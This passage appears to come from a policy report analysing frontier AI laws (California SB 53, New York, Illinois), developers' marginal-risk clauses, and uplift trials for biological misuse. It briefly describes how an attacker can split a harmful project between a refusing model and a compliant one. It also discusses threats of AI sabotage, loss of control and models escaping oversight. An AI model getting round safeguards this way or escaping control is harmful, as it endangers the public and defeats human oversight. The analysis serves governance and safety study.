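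The harm thresholds determine which risks a developer must write about, not which models it may release. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They choose their own capability thresholds, and the act sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes this as "a very light-touch approach".

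Let *D* be the number of people killed or seriously injured in one incident of a listed kind, and *L* the property loss. A developer has to judge whether

P[(D > 50 or L > $1 billion) and the model materially contributes]

is large enough to be "material". Apart from the exclusions, the definition subtracts nothing for harm that would have happened anyway. In the earlier example, 12 of 100 novices succeed with a new model and 10 would succeed with existing ones. If every success killed more than 50 people and the new model materially contributed to all twelve, all twelve would count, even though the release added only two.

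### The case for absolute numbers

SB 53's harm threshold is fixed, so it does not change when another company releases a model. Two equally capable models can both pose a catastrophic risk under the law, whereas Meta's 2025 uniqueness test could have cleared both.

Deaths are also easier to establish than counterfactuals, because investigators can count the victims of an attack but cannot observe how many people would have died if the attacker had used something else. In California, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about is one kind of critical safety incident. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those deadlines are too short for an uplift trial. The developer still has to judge whether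 its model materially contributed to the harm, but logs of what the attacker asked the model may be enough for that.

Absolute numbers also suit the office that receives the reports, because an emergency service has to prepare for the total number of casualties, whether or not another chatbot would have given the attacker the same help.

California's legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough and called for "standardized, and objective reporting". A shared definition of harm partly achieves this because every large developer has to address the same kind of event, but it does not require them to use the same tests or control groups.

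The definition's main weakness is that it standardises the size of a catastrophe but not its probability. A 1-in-10 chance of killing 60 people means 6 expected deaths, and a 1-in-10,000 chance means 0.006. The act does not specify how probable such an incident must be for the risk to count as "material", so two developers could choose very different thresholds and both believe they were complying.

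The definition also does not adjust the dollar figure for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers each year, so that they keep up with the frontier. The review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the dollar figure.

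### Information available without a foundation model

SB 53 excludes the risk from information that a frontier model outputs if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Such sources include textbooks, journal articles and government websites, but not open-weight language models. The act defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general outputs and adaptable to many tasks. It sets no minimum amount of computing power, so even small language models usually count as foundation models.

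This is a counterfactual baseline because it consists of today's public information without foundation models. It includes a paper published last month but not an answer that a downloadable model gave last month.

Some exclusion of this kind is hard to avoid, because without one a developer might have to treat a model that quotes an encyclopedia as a source of catastrophic risk. Limiting the exclusion to information available from sources other than AI models matters just as much. Otherwise, a single open-weight release could make dangerous advice "public" and remove it from every later developer's assessment.

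The boundary is not always clear, however. If someone copies an open-weight model's answer onto a website, the website is literally a source other than a foundation model, but the information came from one. If courts considered only where people can now find the information, the baseline would gradually include more AI-written text. Courts could prevent this by considering where the information originated, but it is often impossible to tell whether a person or a model wrote a web page.

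Specialised AI tools are another difficult case. A program built only to predict how proteins fold is probably not a foundation model, because it is not designed for general outputs. Its published predictions could therefore count as public information, even though an AI model produced them.

The exclusion covers only information. If a model acting on its own finds a publicly documented software flaw and uses it to attack a company, the risk comes from what the model did, so the developer cannot exclude that risk just because the flaw was public.

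### A published paper and an open-weight model

If a journal article describes a method for making a dangerous toxin and a model repeats the method on request, the risk from that information is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if the toxin could kill thousands. This is true even if the user might never have found the article. Convenience and speed can be real forms of uplift, but the exclusion applies regardless, as long as the public source has the information in a similar form.

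The result may change if the model does more than repeat the article. It might combine forty papers into one protocol, adapt the protocol to the user's equipment and work out why the user's last attempt failed. Even if each fact is public, advice about that failed attempt is not. The exclusion would then probably not apply, and the developer would have to consider whether the help was expert-level and could materially contribute to mass casualties. This seems a sensible limit on the exclusion because information alone may not be the main obstacle to an attack, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024.

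In the second case, the only public source of the same troubleshooting advice is an open-weight model, and a new frontier model then gives it too. Suppose a novice's chance of success is 3% with internet search alone and 10% with either model. The new model provides no uplift over the open-weight one, but its uplift ratio over search is about 3.3. The exclusion does not apply, so the developer cannot leave this risk out of its assessment on the ground that the advice is already public.

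### What "materially" leaves undecided

The developer in the second case could also argue that the new model did not "materially contribute" to the attack, because the attacker could have used the open model instead. SB 53 does not define "materially", so the outcome would depend on how a court reads the word.

| Situation | Harm would not have happened without the model | Model played more than a trivial part |
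|---|---|---|
| A novice relies on the model's advice and has no substitute | Yes | Yes |
| A novice relies on the model's advice but could have used an equal open model | No | Yes |
| An expert team saves one month of a two-year project | Probably not | Arguable |
| An attacker uses the model only to correct spelling | No | No |

California's civil courts usually ask whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in a harm, which normally means that the harm would not have happened without it. They make an exception for independent causes that operate together, such as two separate fires that together burn down a house. The case of an attacker who used one model and ignored an equally good one does not fit neatly under either the rule or the exception. SB 53 is also mainly a disclosure law, so a court might not apply the test to it at all.

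The wording of the public-information exclusion favours the broader reading, under which a model can contribute materially even if a substitute exists. Legislators accepted public alternatives as a reason to disregard a risk, except when the source is a foundation model. That exception would have little effect if the existence of an open model also meant that a new model had not materially contributed. Meta's 2026 phrase "substantially contribute" is similarly ambiguous, but lacks this clue to its meaning.

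SB 53 also excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. If a criminal group used a specialised program to disable hospital computers and a frontier model to translate its ransom note, the model's developer would probably not have to count the harm, because the other program did the damage. The exclusion would not apply if the frontier model had found the flaw that the program exploited.

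This exclusion of harms without a material contribution is technically redundant, because the definition of catastrophic risk already requires one. It is still useful because it reassures developers whose models become parts of larger products, and makes clear that combining a model with other software is not in itself a defence.

SB 53's remaining exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government. It is unrelated to counterfactual baselines because it concerns who uses the model rather than what else is available.

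### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, began with a more explicit comparison. Its 2024 drafts defined a hazardous capability as one that could enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without access to a "covered model", meaning roughly one as large as today's frontier models. Because the baseline excluded all covered models, a developer could not have escaped the definition by arguing that a competitor's equally large model had the same capability.

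Legislators later replaced this wording with a list of critical harms that a covered model caused or materially enabled. These harms involved mass casualties or, in some cases, at least $500 million in damage. The final bill excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. A small open-weight model was not a covered model, so it could be one of those sources. Under SB 53, no foundation model can be such a source.

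SB 53 is more lenient in another respect, because it does not mention an ordinary person. A method in an obscure but openly available thesis might count as public information under SB 53, even if only a specialist would know where to look.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Early versions of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured. Legislators later halved that number, which brought smaller disasters into the definition, but late amendments narrowed it by adding the exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and lost share value. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported on 11 September 2025 that legislators had added these exclusions to address opponents' concerns. It also reported that they had dropped a requirement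 for independent audits from 2030 and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The public-information exclusion was therefore partly a concession to critics of the bill. The words "other than a foundation model" keep existing AI models out of the baseline, which makes the concession much smaller.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The original act used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 people. Harm that a person inflicted using a model counted only if, among other conditions, the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it.

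The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that text and adopted California's definition almost word for word. It contains the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, the same kinds of incident and the same three exclusions, including the reference to "a source other than a foundation model". The change made New York's law consistent with California's but removed a more detailed rule about causation.

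The two states differ more in procedure. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The shorter deadline strengthens the case for a definition based on observable harm.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the definition is virtually identical to those of the other two states. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later.

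The law firm's summary describes the excluded information only as "already publicly available", and the California committee's list of amendments shortened its state's exclusion in a similar way. A reader relying on either could conclude that advice from an open-weight model is public information. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage has the same restriction as the California and New York laws.

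Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits. These could matter for baselines because auditors will see unredacted information and may be able to find out which sources a developer treated as public. But they check whether the developer complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and the law does not set a standard control group or a threshold for "material".

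### Federal proposals

Congress could override all three definitions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

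A duty of care usually involves asking what a reasonable company would have done, so unlike a casualty figure, it could bring industry practice into the assessment. The power to block a release would also go well beyond the disclosure duties in the state laws. Both proposals were drafts. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described California, New York and Illinois as governing the most powerful models, and argued that mandatory transparency was the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

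### Developers with two definitions

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one document for legal compliance and another for their own safety policy, and "catastrophic" means different things in the two documents.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic declines in a footnote to adopt any statutory definition and leaves laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". Its threshold for novel weapons refers to harm at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people, or about 140,000 times the casualty threshold in SB 53.

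Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* shortly before the act took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and has its own tiers of model capability. Anthropic kept the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

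The separation has legal consequences because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the act. Anthropic could face a penalty for breaking a promise in its compliance framework, but a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy does not have the same legal force. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But a statement that catastrophic risk is low could be true in Anthropic's sense and still give readers little information about the chance of an incident that injures 60 people.

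OpenAI makes a similar distinction. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company warns that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

| | *Frontier Governance Framework* | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compliance with frontier AI laws | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks |
| Amount of harm | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
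| Models | Those that meet the legal definitions | Does not depend on legal computing thresholds |
| Main areas | Cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |

OpenAI's single document for California and the EU mixes their categories. It treats California's list of crimes that a model might commit on its own as part of loss of control, one of the EU's four risks. The document also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU Code requires but California's definition does not mention.

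OpenAI's harm threshold also differs slightly from California's. It refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas the act counts deaths and serious injuries together. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 400 would exceed the legal threshold but not OpenAI's number. OpenAI presents the number as one example of severe harm, so its framework could still cover such an attack.

The baselines in SB 53 and OpenAI's framework also do not match exactly. If a model repeats a dangerous method from a paper published in 2024, SB 53 excludes the risk because the paper is public. OpenAI's middle tier for CBRN compares the model with the tools of 2021, before the paper existed, so the same answer could count as assistance from the model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's baseline may be the broader one, because the public resources in its lowest tier could include open-weight models, which California's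 exclusion does not cover.

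## Whether a competitor's weaker safeguards should count

OpenAI and Anthropic consider how carefully competitors control their models, as well as what those models can do. Each has reserved the right to use weaker safeguards if a competitor does. OpenAI treats this as an exception to its normal rules. Anthropic did too until February 2026, when it turned its most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry.

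### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025, in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*. It applies if another developer has a model at the High or Critical level in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, but lacks safeguards "comparable" to OpenAI's. According to Williams and colleagues, who reproduce the provision, the framework's first version had nothing like it. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, subject to four conditions that OpenAI also summarised when it announced the new version:

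- It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has occurred.
- It judges that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

These conditions appear to still be in force as of December 2026, because OpenAI has announced a replacement for version 2 but continues to use version 2.

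OpenAI included the fourth condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition only limits how far such a race can go. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, three developers all score 8, and one drops to 3. The other two could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the first. Only the second condition could rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk.

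The exception also covers the Critical level, where OpenAI's normal rule is much stricter. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The exception mentions the level of safeguards but not the halt, so it is unclear whether a careless competitor could free OpenAI from that promise. This began to matter in practice when Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

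### From an emergency clause to a general policy

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a much narrower exception. As Williams and colleagues describe it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. AI also had to be useful for stopping that actor, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

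In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a footnote about a more ordinary situation. The footnote applied if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

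The footnote remained in version 2.2, from May 2025. Anthropic introduced that version as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In version 3, Anthropic describes its previous policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did. This fairly describes the main commitment but leaves out the footnote.

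Since version 3 of its framework, Anthropic has listed both the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt for each capability threshold. The two sets are similar for known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard. They differ more for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, monitor all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

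Anthropic also has a formal procedure for arguments about competitors. It defines a "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and it relies partly on such an argument to proceed, it must publish:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
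- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the analysis must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it themselves.

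| | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the competitor | Rigorous confirmation | No stated standard | Must publish what it knows |
| Own safeguards | Must be stronger than the competitor's | No such condition | No such condition when competitors are weaker |
| Disclosure | The change itself, with supporting information | The overall risk from AI | Absolute risk and the four items above |
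| Efforts towards regulation | Not a condition | Required | Must report them |

OpenAI's limits mainly concern the result, while Anthropic's current ones mainly concern procedure. Anthropic could follow its procedure and still end up with weaker safeguards than the competitor it cited, but OpenAI could meet all four of its conditions without giving an estimate of the total risk.

Google DeepMind revised its position more quickly. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line, its broadest exception, about seven months later, in September. The new version, which Williams and colleagues quote, kept the reasoning behind the line. It still described some safeguards as effective only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and it kept the provision for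 adjusting security levels.

### When competitors are more careful

Anthropic also lets competitors' conduct raise its standards. An appendix to version 3.4 describes three situations. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, delaying development and deployment if necessary |
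| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, with delays if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily with a delay |

These promises do not cover perhaps the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to pause. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

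The gap has mattered more since November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although this was uncertain. Anthropic may therefore be about to develop a highly capable model. But OpenAI also rates its latest Astra model High for self-improvement, so Anthropic would struggle to show clear evidence that no competitor is close. Neither promise to delay would apply unless every close competitor can also make a strong safety argument.

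### The collective action argument

The best argument for considering competitors is that no single company controls the total risk from AI, which Anthropic calls a collective action problem. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

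In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about safety frameworks at the Carnegie Endowment before joining Anthropic, described AI as a "high-stakes, global technology race". Williams and colleagues quote him to explain why companies might worry about the cost of safeguards, but add that safety can also be an advantage, since it can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for regulation. None of the frameworks gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards.

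A simple model shows when the argument works. Suppose a careful and a careless developer share a fixed number of users, and risk grows with use. The careless developer's model has a risk of 5 per unit of use. The careful developer's has a risk of 1 with strict safeguards and 2 with relaxed ones. If the careful developer has a share *s* of all use and a risk per unit of *r*, then

total risk = s × r + (1 − s) × 5

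| Careful developer's choice | Its share | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and its users switch to the other model | 0% | 5.0 |
| Keeps strict safeguards and loses many users | 20% | 4.2 |
| Relaxes its safeguards and keeps its users | 50% | 3.5 |
| Keeps strict safeguards and loses few users | 40% | 3.4 |
| Copies the careless developer | 50% | 5.0 |

In this example, pausing is as bad as copying the careless developer, which supports Anthropic's concern. Whether the careful developer should relax its safeguards depends on how many users strict safeguards would drive away. Strict safeguards are better as long as the developer keeps more than 37.5% of all use. A filter that blocks only questions about making weapons probably drives away few customers, so the argument is a stronger reason to avoid a long pause in development than to remove such a filter.

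The model also assumes that risk follows market share. An attacker looking for the most permissive AI model would almost always choose the careless developer's, so the careful developer's market share would hardly matter.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allows this because its promises about competitors do not prevent Anthropic from being more cautious. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that when many actors can build powerful AI, it matters enormously how they build it. The pause suggests that Anthropic does not consider every unilateral pause self-defeating. However, a temporary pause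 is a limited test of the argument that such pauses are self-defeating, because a company can lose some sales without losing its place at the frontier.

Collective action problems usually need collective solutions, such as rules that bind every major developer. Under such rules, a careful company would have less reason to fear that a careless one would overtake it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such rules would have to apply in several countries to work fully, so Anthropic recommends that governments harmonise them.

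### Three steps a company has to get right

Williams and colleagues accept that it seems reasonable for a company to relax safeguards that no longer make the world safer, but they object that a company would struggle to know when this is true. It would have to establish three things, and none of the frameworks they examined explains how.

The company would first determine whether the competitor's model has passed a dangerous threshold. This is hard even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely solely on published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. Companies sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but this requires the competitor's cooperation.

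The company must also determine whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Some safeguards are secret, and others are hard to detect from a model's answers. Two companies may use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably judge a competitor's safeguards when it lacks a rigorous way to evaluate its own.

Finally, the company has to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Even if it had an 80% chance of getting each step right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The errors may also be biased, because a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to overestimate its competitor's model and underestimate its competitor's safeguards. Both mistakes would lead it to relax its own safeguards.

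### Attackers may not use the most dangerous model

For misuse, the last step depends on whether the competitor's dangerous model is a full substitute. It is one only if attackers know about it, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from combining models. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely. Switching may be hardest when the dangerous model is open-weight, because an attacker used to a chatbot would need computing equipment and some technical skill to run it.

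Suppose 100 novices attempt an attack. Each has a 3% chance of succeeding with internet search alone and a 12% chance with either company's model if that model has no safeguards. The competitor's model has no safeguards, and the better-known company is considering removing its own.

| Situation | Expected successes before | Expected successes after |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 12 | 12 |
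| Only 40 novices know about the competitor's model or can use it | 6.6 | 12 |
| All 100 can use it, but the two models together give a 15% chance | 12 | 15 |

In the second case, the company would nearly double the number of successful attacks, even though an equally dangerous model was already available.

Williams and colleagues cite *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which describes how an attacker can split a harmful project between two models. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that does not. If the strong model also stops refusing, the attacker can use it for the whole project.

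### Accidents and loss of control

The argument is weaker for accidents, because people harmed by a chatbot usually did not seek out the most dangerous one. Examples from Williams and colleagues include bad health advice, help with suicide and worsening mental illness. Suppose a model causes 1 serious harm per million users with safeguards and 5 without them. A company without safeguards that has 10 million users causes 50 harms, and a company with safeguards that has 100 million users causes 100. If the larger company removed its safeguards, the total would rise from 150 to 550.

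These examples are more of a problem for the general principle than for OpenAI's exception, which covers only risks of severe harm in the areas that OpenAI tracks. A model that escaped human control is more relevant to the exception. Williams and colleagues point out that several such models could amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to control. A second dangerous model could therefore more than double the risk.

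OpenAI's exception nevertheless covers all of its tracked areas, including AI self-improvement. Google makes no such allowance for releasing models that could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI could still refuse to relax its safeguards in this area because doing so would increase overall risk, but excluding self-improvement from the exception would be clearer.

### The race to the bottom

Even if companies assessed each other perfectly, their standards could fall. If each uses its competitors as the baseline, the least responsible company sets the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues warn that one defector could cause standards to fall suddenly as others try to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Standards could also decline in many small steps, like the drift of a post-AI baseline.

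They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest precedent they identify is biological research, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are under strict oversight, which most AI developers lack. The EU's AI Office has similarly told companies to rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

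A company's decision can also change the baseline it relies on. Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems, but a competitor's future risk is avoidable if the competitor would respond to what Anthropic does. Two companies might each continue because they expect the other to, even though both would have stopped if they could have agreed to. Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors are meant to help with this, and could lead companies to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them, if they can show each other convincing evidence of those safeguards.

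### Responsibility when others would cause the harm anyway

A company that lowers its safeguards might also become liable for the harm that follows. Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine. Some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable anyway, although none could have prevented the illness alone.

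The analogy fits best when several models contribute to one person's injury, for example if someone uses them to make fake sexual images of the same victim. It fits less well when an attacker uses only one model, since the other developers did not contribute to that attack. Williams and colleagues also point out that a company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it would struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

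The harsher complaint in *Marginal risk is BS* is that the concept can excuse unacceptable risk-taking. This complaint is partly moral, so better measurements would not resolve it. A company may be wrong to take part in something that could kill many people, even if it correctly predicts that its restraint would change nothing.

Defenders can reply that restraint with no effect on the danger protects nobody, and may cause a careful company to lose its influence over the rest of the industry. But this assumes that restraint has no effect, and small differences in attackers' knowledge or in the number of users can make the effect large. Defenders can also point out that comparing risks does not oblige a company to accept them. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risk, for example, makes it harder to hide a dangerous situation by citing a small marginal risk, though disclosure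 does not reduce the danger.

### Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports

Anthropic does not appear to have needed this argument in either of the Risk Reports it has published under version 3. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, gave the company's view of both marginal and absolute risk for four threats. Marginal risk meant the risk from Anthropic's systems beyond that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk meant the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

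Anthropic's definition of absolute risk is unusual because it in effect assumes that every developer behaves as Anthropic does. This has the advantage that a careless competitor cannot make Anthropic look better. But if competitors are more careless than Anthropic, the real total risk could be much higher than the reported one.

| Threat | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
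| Automated research | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society because the risks were low and staying in business let it do potentially beneficial things. The second reason resembles the collective action argument, but Anthropic did not have to justify a high level of risk by pointing to competitors.

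In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disputed the "very low" rating for automated research if it had relied only on the evidence in the February report. It added that later evidence showed that the model could not do research in key domains. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

The second report came out in August and covered the situation on 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed that it again covered both absolute and marginal risk. Two ratings had worsened, but neither was above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One was for misalignment, the new name for the sabotage category. The other was for known chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic disclosed an unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters. On those ratings, the special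 procedure for marginal risk would not have applied, because it requires high industry-wide risk.

Outside reviewers have partly confirmed the low ratings. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report, and urged it to request one next time.

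Anthropic must publish another report by mid-February 2027. Since it now says it has met its threshold for automated research, it may find it harder to rate every risk as low. If it rated the industry-wide risk as high and still wanted to proceed because of its competitors, it would have to use the special procedure and explain the comparison publicly.

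## What control groups in uplift trials measure

A developer has to find out what people can do without its model, whichever baseline it names. The most direct method is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with a control group that does not. Whatever the control group can use becomes the baseline in practice, even if the developer's framework has a different one. In the main biology and chemistry trials since 2025, control groups have had the internet but no AI models. This is close to Google DeepMind's "baseline without generative AI", but it differs from OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools and Anthropic's baseline of 2023 AI models.

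### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers in a threat scenario, such as novices with little laboratory experience. They randomly assign each person to use the model or join the control group, which tends to even out differences in talent and motivation. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores or success rates.

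Chance also affects the result, so researchers report a range around it. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. If the interval for an uplift ratio runs from 0.5 to 3, the data are consistent with the AI model halving people's chances of success, tripling them or making no difference.

OpenAI and RAND, a research organisation, each published an early trial in 2024. Both gave the control group internet access, asked participants for written answers or plans, and found no statistically significant benefit from the language models of the time. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

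Uplift trials are still uncommon. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

### Five trials since 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that modelled steps in producing a virus, without using any dangerous pathogen. The control group had only the internet, while the other group also had the latest models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

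The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, the estimated uplift ratio for a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team added this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished. It is therefore weaker evidence than the main test, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

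The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests for which the team had expert scores. Assignment was only partly random because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

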